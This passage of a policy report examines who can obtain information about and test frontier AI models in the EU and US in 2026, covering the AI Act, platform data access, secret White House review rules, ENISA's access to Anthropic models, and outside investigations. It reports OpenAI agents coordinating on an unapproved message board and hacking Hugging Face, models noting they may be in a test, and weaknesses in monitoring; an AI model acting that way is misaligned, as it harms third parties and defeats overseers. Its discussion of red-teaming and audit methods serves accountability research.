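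Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models broke out during internal tests. One possible reply from the Commission is that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack on Hugging Face.

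The better reply is that the incidents are evidence about products already on sale. Developers of the riskiest models have to assess and reduce the risks and keep the models secure. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, not its release. A company that could not contain one model in July may have the same weakness in the systems around models that Europeans already use, and the AI Office can surely ask about those systems. But if the lawyers are right about everything else, the office would have the least power over unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

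In the OpenAI case, the public learned a great deal without any legal demand. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators it had invited, published their own analysis the same day. They worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the American non-profit filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy, rightly cites this as an example of prompt disclosure. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and a company with a more embarrassing incident might not invite any.

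### What a human rights authority can ask for

Suppose an equality body suspects that a recruitment tool built on a frontier model marks down older applicants. Article 77 of the AI Act gives national authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to any documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems, if they need it to do their job. If the documents don't settle whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, to organise a test of the tool.

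The equality body's power covers the recruitment tool, not the model underneath. The tool's maker will have received the shorter set of documents from the model's developer, so the equality body may be able to see those, but it has no clear way to get the developer's full file. If people ask a general chatbot to rank job applicants, there may be no high-risk product to investigate.

For now, authorities also have little to request, because the documents are not yet required. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Authorities still have their older powers under equality or data protection law, which are considerable in some countries.

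The Commission's proposal for those amendments, published in November 2025, also revised Article 77. Under the proposal, an equality body would send its request to the market surveillance authority, which would have to obtain the material from the company if it did not already hold it. This has advantages, since a small equality body would have the support of a larger regulator, and the proposed wording covers "information" as well as documentation. But investigators would have to go through another authority, with its own priorities, to get the evidence.

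### Researchers, and the law on platforms

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and equality bodies to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information they obtain, although authorities can share material with each other to enforce the Act. Anyone in the EU can request Commission documents under a general access law. The Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. At least one of those exceptions would apply to a request for a developer's file.

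Europe has tried a different approach with social media. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, researchers can obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and needs it to study systemic risks in the EU. She must also disclose her funding and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that it lacks the data or that sharing it would expose trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative. Researchers at non-profits who meet some of these conditions can also get data that is publicly accessible on the platform.

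Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) compared the two laws in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* and found that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no equivalent right to data. They distinguish audits by the developer's own staff, by contractors it pays, and by people with no contract with it, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. Independent auditors lack the paid contractor's reason to go easy on a client, but they depend on whatever access the company volunteers, which is sometimes only paperwork about how it built the system.

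Hartmann and colleagues call for a right to access data and models under the AI Act, at least for high-risk systems. They also think Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is too narrow, and want it to give journalists and campaign groups, as well as academics, access to platform data. They worry that large platforms could use their market power against outside auditors, which would be harder if more kinds of groups did audits.

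An AI chatbot can fall under Article 40 if it is part of a service that the Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is a designated platform, and its chatbot Grok is built into it. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into how X had deployed Grok. It is less clear whether ChatGPT is covered, because it is a separate service. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over six months of 2025, and the Commission began to consider whether it counts as a very large search engine. Article 40 duties start only after the Commission designates a service, even if it already has enough users.

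Article 40 would let a vetted researcher ask how often real chatbot users mention self-harm, which the auditor in Hadfield's example had no way to find out. The researcher would be much less likely to get training records, or a developer's tests of whether its model could help make a weapon.

### State laws and subpoenas in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the file the AI Act requires. Some states have laws on frontier models, including New York and California, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

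California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. EU law is difficult to apply to such models.

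New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours.

California's law gives the public more safety information than the AI Act, which does not require developers to publish their risk assessments. But it gives regulators far less, because it has no equivalent of the AI Act's Articles 91 to 93, and the state's emergency services office cannot demand a developer's training records or run its own tests. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so residents will see only anonymised annual summaries of them.

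A developer may also cut material from the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the full version for five years.

Federal agencies can also use older powers to get information. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can obtain internal documents that no transparency law requires a company to publish. But the agency must suspect a breach of consumer law, and it keeps what it receives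 confidential. The public usually learns the contents only if the case ends in a complaint, a settlement or a trial.

### The seven pages the White House won't publish

The federal government has its own source of information about new models, and has kept even the rules for it secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to agree on a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers who take part give the government exclusive access to a powerful model for up to 30 days. "Trusted partners" can then use the model before the public. The order classifies the process for deciding which models are powerful enough to be covered, but not the framework.

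Participation is voluntary, but developers had reason to take it seriously. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export control powers, and the company suspended access to two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls at the end of June. These details come from Protect Democracy, which is suing the government and so presents one side's case.

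On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the White House's AI framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff explained it to selected companies. Only participants would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders have learned about its scope only through leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing sources briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

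Senators and outside organisations both called for publication. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) calls its "opaque standards". In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity, signed a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions.

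The letter also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture. This fear is sensible because outside watchdogs do not know what rule the government's decisions are supposed to follow. Smaller rivals, who might otherwise complain of favouritism, are in much the same position. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration mostly left small and open-source companies out of its discussions.

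Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) judged that these pages revealed the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the terms of a related scheme for sharing software vulnerabilities.

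On 30 October, the government refused to release any of its 30 records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework itself takes up seven pages, and a draft of the executive order, which the government gave as its record on legal authority, takes up another seven. The remaining 46 pages are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

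The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document afterwards, which American rules sometimes allow. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November, and by early December there was no report that the White House had published the framework. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. Until then, most of the people who might check the reviewers don't know the rules that the companies under review already know.

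### What a fuller version changed

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives one of the few direct answers to how much difference withheld material makes, because METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend).

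METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The material missing from the public version did not reverse the conclusion that risk was low, but it weakened one of the reasons for it. This could matter more later. Limited capability offers less protection with each new model, so a claim of low risk has to rely more on safeguards such as monitoring, and someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in monitoring.

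The public benefits from METR having read the examples, because it now knows whether they support a higher or lower estimate. But it has to trust METR about how much they matter, and METR could read them only because Anthropic let it. If the public version had included a note that the missing examples concerned weaknesses in monitoring, other readers could have adjusted their own estimates without seeing them.

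## Who can test frontier models, and on whose terms?

METR could check Anthropic's risk report against the withheld examples because Anthropic agreed to show them. Most outside testing of frontier models depends on the developer's consent. Anyone can pay to query a released model, but a tester who wants more access has to ask the developer, who sets the terms.

How much a tester can learn from the public version of a model depends on the question. An equality body can send a chatbot CVs and learn a lot about whether it marks down older job applicants. An evaluator will learn much less from the public version about whether a model could help build a weapon if someone got round its safeguards.

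### What each level of access reveals

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A tester who can only send queries has to guess which ones will make the model fail. She often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, and she can't see why the model answered as it did. With the weights, she can calculate how small changes to a prompt would change the answer, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. She can also train it a little further (fine-tuning), which sometimes brings back dangerous abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

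Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, such as access to the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. The table also lists some kinds of access that evaluators have used since.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | How the product answers the questions a tester thought of | Rare failures, and the causes of any failure |
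| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards | How hard it is to get round them |
| Reasoning logs | Whether the model wrote down a plan to cheat, or a suspicion that it was in a test | Anything it did not write down |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training suppressed | How often ordinary users would meet them |
| Weights and internal activity | Prompts that reliably break the model, and some of the processes behind an answer | Internal activity that nobody can yet interpret |
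| Training data, documents and staff interviews | Where a behaviour came from, and what the developer knew about it | Problems that the developer never looked for |

Testers who can only query a model can miss rare failures. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 10,000 messages of the kind that people in distress write, and every answer is acceptable. By a standard rule of thumb, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, or below 3 in 10,000 here. If the chatbot receives a million such messages in a month, as many as 300 could still get a harmful answer. To bring that figure down to 3, the tester would have to send a million messages herself without a failure. The estimate also holds only if her messages resemble real ones, which she can't check without data on how people use the product.

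Reasoning logs also help because models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Someone who sees only the final answers would miss this and might take good behaviour at face value, even if the model would have behaved differently with a real user.

Casper and colleagues suggested ways for auditors to test models without developers handing over the weights. Auditors could run their tests through software that prevents them from copying the model, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, under contracts that penalise leaks.

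Since then, developers have given a few evaluators some of this deeper access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and on extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR could read the models' reasoning, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the report. METR's publications list, *Updates*, records that a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI.

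Developers have largely accepted that some outsiders need more than the ability to query a model, and the debate is now about which outsiders should get more access and on what terms. None of the evaluations on METR's list concerns discrimination or privacy. Human rights testers can do much of their work with queries alone, but they would need the training data to find out why a model disadvantages older applicants, and no developer has a routine way for them to request it.

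### ENISA and the Mythos models

Regulators can also have trouble getting access to frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and said it would not release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos for defensive security work. Twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure got access, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was among the first outside the United States to try Mythos, but no EU body had access.

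The European Commission wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to the model. It held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but The Next Web reported that progress stalled. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

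Commission officials then met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. The company offered to let ENISA join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the two sides still had to agree on conditions, including how ENISA would keep the model secure. An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

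On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited version that Anthropic had released widely that same week. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models for everyone, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, so European officials had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of it.

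Some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Brussels opened its own talks with Washington.

When the restrictions ended on 30 June, Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. On 10 September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then ENISA had also received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). It had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September.

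ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's version. This matters because testing a model with its safeguards on cannot easily show what the model could do without them.

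ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by invitation, not through the Commission's power to demand it under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* gives the Act too much credit by presenting this access as one of the first clear examples of the Act working as intended. It credits Article 55, but that article sets duties for developers. The approach of August may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

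A regulator outside a developer's home country therefore needs permission from both the company and its government. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that the company's permission depends a good deal on which company it is, since both developers are American and one took a week. The government's decision is harder to influence. The Commission can threaten a developer with fines, but a company facing both a European demand and an American ban would very likely obey the ban. Britain is a close American ally with an experienced testing institute, but it got no exemption in June, and its institute reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1.

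The Commission published an action plan in July and acknowledged that access to frontier models increasingly depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", as The Record reported. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are to draft a "blueprint" for access to models with advanced cybersecurity skills. It is to include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The Commission also plans a secure testing platform and, from 2027, an EU capacity for evaluating models.

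The plan has no legal force. A European testing platform would also be of limited use if the model ran on American servers that Washington could order a company to switch off. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities without relying on developers' own statements. That is a reasonable goal, but the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, and even a much larger team would need access to the model.

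Human rights testers would not qualify for any of the access that ENISA negotiated. Project Glasswing and ENISA's permission are both for defensive security, so ENISA could not let an equality body use Mythos 5 to look for discrimination. The planned blueprint is for cybersecurity too. The evaluation capacity is more promising, because the European Commission describes its purpose as strengthening outside assessment of AI "capabilities and risks" and mentions cybersecurity as one part of that. The Commission intends to develop criteria for independent evaluators by 2027. If those criteria require only skill in security testing, most human rights groups will not meet them.

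### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research got much closer access to a developer's records when OpenAI invited them to study how its agents had come to hack Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) publicly sets out the terms in detail.

The three investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent a total of six days there between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, which pay for automated use of a model.

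They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

In late July, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. The table compares those needs with what OpenAI provided.

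| What METR thought a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the models, but not the main one, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
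| Weeks or months | Six days |

The extra visits led the investigators to revise and expand their report substantially. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Before the third, they told OpenAI that this evidence was incomplete, and it gave them almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but the original agreement had promised only two days, and a less cooperative company could have stopped there.

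Even with six days, three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not noted in the text, and they stated that it had not.

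### Was the investigation independent?

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement in a footnote. METR needs good relations with developers and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. The investigators acknowledge that both concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its investigation was under way.

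METR has never presented itself as a regulator. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR had not meant to claim that it audits companies or provides "meaningful oversight". When a reader questioned the cuts to an earlier report, Sato, who works at METR, replied that such a company review was reasonable for a publication not meant as formal oversight. This is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't explain who was providing formal oversight. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody with legal powers had published a comparable investigation.

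On the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI could edit the text, and it would decide whether to invite METR next time. Another commenter objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, since OpenAI's agents had also compromised the company's own systems and the investigators could not look into that. A third thought METR should have withdrawn publicly rather than study the incident without records from its beginning. Others replied that the report was far better than having only the company's account.

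The critics' phrase "in any sense" goes too far. Three outsiders read raw records that no law obliged OpenAI to show them, spoke to its researchers and published conclusions they were willing to defend. The free credits are also weak grounds for suspicion, because they were used for the investigation itself. But the critics are right that an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to choose gentler words, even if she never changes a finding. This point is largely conceded in the footnote.

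METR (2025) had already worked under similar terms when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model. It was bound by a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's guidelines defined which recommendations were in scope, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

A human rights group would have had no obvious role in the investigation of the attack. OpenAI chose investigators who specialise in how AI agents misbehave, which made sense for the seven questions. A privacy group would have asked whose data the agents had reached, but that concerns the extent of the breach, which the agreement excluded.

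### Investigators who would not need an invitation

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face noticed the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack, while OpenAI held the records of what the agents had been doing and why.

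Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body that could obtain such records without the company's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their proposal, which they based on the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The body could compel documents and testimony, would have staff able to examine the systems involved, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could investigate only after clearly defined events, would have to limit its inquiry to the incident, and would keep certain information confidential. Arnold and Llerena also suggest giving one agency priority, so that a company would not face several investigations of the same event.

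This proposal would fix most of what the critics disliked about METR's terms. Investigators could decide which dates mattered and would not have to worry about being invited back. The law could also require developers to preserve their records, as aircraft operators must preserve wreckage. This would have been useful at OpenAI, where METR arrived too late to access the main model. The proposal wouldn't help with problems that never produce an incident, so it could supplement routine testing but not replace it.

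Members of Congress have concentrated on routine checks. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, describes a system of licensed private verifiers that would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. This system resembles Hadfield's regulatory market and leaves the same gap for civil society.

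An audit that covers only security would not examine human rights. Arnold and Llerena's investigator might, depending on which events trigger an investigation. Unlike a hacking attack, which has a date and a victim who raises the alarm, discrimination by a hiring tool can go on for years without a distinct incident or a complaint, because rejected applicants rarely know that a machine marked them down. A law could add a trigger for such cases, such as a court finding or a formal request from an equality body.

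Air-crash investigations offer a useful precedent for involving civil society. The Transportation Safety Board lets organisations with relevant technical knowledge take part in its investigations, and pilots' unions often join the manufacturer and the airline. It does not let anyone take part on behalf of people seeking compensation. A body investigating AI incidents under the same rules might admit a union whose members use a system at work, or a human rights group with technical staff, but not lawyers for people the system harmed.

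### Promises and resident teams

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House commitments of September 2026, also addresses outside assessment. A commitment is weaker than a statute because a tester whom a company turns away cannot enforce it. Access for human rights testers depends heavily on who picks the assessor and what counts as a risk. If a developer can keep its promise by hiring a security firm to test for cyberattacks and biological weapons, it does not have to give access to anyone who studies discrimination or surveillance.

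Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the labs. A permanent team could avoid some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. It would already know the systems when something went wrong, and it could ask for records soon after they were made. But the leading Western developers are American, and under the directive of 12 June, an EU team in San Francisco would have lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that day. Human rights testers could qualify if the EU filled some of the posts with people from equality bodies or data protection authorities, but campaign groups probably could not, since these would be official teams.

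### Testing without asking

A tester can also bypass the developer's selection process by opening an ordinary account, but this is risky. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what much safety testing consists of, and a company that dislikes the results can close her account or threaten to sue. After the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, the company banned him.

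In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers from losing their accounts. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, a university or non-profit could decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues thought that the companies' own programmes for researchers were no substitute, because those programmes admit too few kinds of people and are not independent of the companies' interests.

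A follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrows more from software security, where outsiders have reported bugs to companies for decades. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

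Whether human rights testers benefit depends on how broad the protections are. Existing American protections mostly cover security. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but it defines such research as looking for security flaws, which doesn't clearly include testing for racial bias. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend that researchers who study bias and similar problems in AI be exempt from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles they described came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service. That reasoning supports Longpre and colleagues' decision to ask the companies themselves for protection.

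To find out whether a model will help the police identify protesters from photographs, a human rights group has to request that help many times, in different ways. The company's terms may well forbid such requests, and the repeated attempts look like abuse to the company. A safe harbour would protect the group if it covered any serious flaw, including harm to people's rights, but not if it covered only "security research".

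Even a broad safe harbour would give a tester only the access a paying customer has. She still couldn't read the model's reasoning logs or test a version without safeguards. But she could test without the developer selecting her, setting her schedule or approving her report.

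## When is it justified to withhold information from civil society?

Developers and governments have some good reasons to restrict access to information. For example, a working method for attacking the internet's encryption would help criminals and hostile states far more than it would help a campaign group. But people often use a good reason for withholding one page to withhold the whole document, so it matters which information each reason covers.

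### What each reason covers

The main reasons are the danger of misuse, trade secrets and personal data.

| Reason | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Steps for making a weapon, software flaws that nobody has fixed, prompts that defeat safeguards, the weights of a dangerous model | Whether the developer tested for a danger, roughly how the model did, who approved its release and under which rule |
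| Trade secrets | Source code, training methods, product plans | Breaches of the law, harm to users, most safety results |
| Personal data | Users' conversations, private details in training data, the identity of victims in incident reports | Totals that identify nobody, and a person's own data |

Information that could be misused is often dangerous only for a limited time. When Google's security researchers find a flaw in another company's software, they normally give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Instructions for how to make a pathogen are dangerous for much longer. Anyone who withholds information on the grounds that it is dangerous should therefore say when they will review that decision.

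EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A new training method easily qualifies. A log of a chatbot encouraging self-harm is a much weaker case, because publishing it might drive away customers but would not help a rival build a better chatbot. Some safety records are harder to classify. A detailed test report can reveal how the developer trained the model, and test questions become less useful once published because later models may learn the answers. The developer can still publish the score and describe the test.

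Human rights groups have more reason than most to respect personal data, and removing names from a conversation about suicide may not be enough to hide who wrote it. But a group needs only totals to learn how often a chatbot mishandles such conversations, so a developer should not be able to cite users' privacy as a reason not to measure harm to them.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

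On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

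America's allies and some companies heard about the discovery before the public did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and said questions about the secrecy were for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, said his company had also received a briefing.

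The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin's price plunged.

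Nobody at the companies or in the US government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only make them somewhat weaker than people thought. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that arose in the absence of this information, including fears that banks would be exposed within days or weeks.

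*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of the better-informed guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove and inferred that someone may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people do.

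Both could be wrong. But foreign intelligence agencies can read the same guidance and employ many cryptographers, so withholding the algorithms' names probably protects less than withholding the method, and it harms the public more. The best argument for withholding the names is that every attacker with a capable AI model would otherwise know where to look. That could justify a delay of weeks or months while the largest services upgrade, but the government has announced no date for lifting the secrecy.

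### What a rights group would need to know

A group can give useful advice without the secret details. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) told readers of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, to keep their software up to date, use unique passwords and turn on two-factor authentication.

Updates protect only future messages, though. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A group that works with dissidents would want to know whether messages the dissidents sent last year are at risk, because some of these people might have to move or leave the country. To find out, the group would need to know which kinds of service are affected and roughly how much an attack would cost, but not how the attack works.

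To judge how the companies and the government responded, the group would also need answers to these questions:

- How long did each company wait before it told the government?
- Who got an early warning, and on what conditions?
- May the government use the weaknesses for surveillance before people have upgraded?
- Who will decide when to publish more, and by what test?

None of the answers contains any mathematics. The dates of discovery are the most sensitive, because a hostile state might use them to work out which generation of AI model can find the weaknesses. But an independent reviewer could read the records and announce how many days each company waited, without giving the dates.

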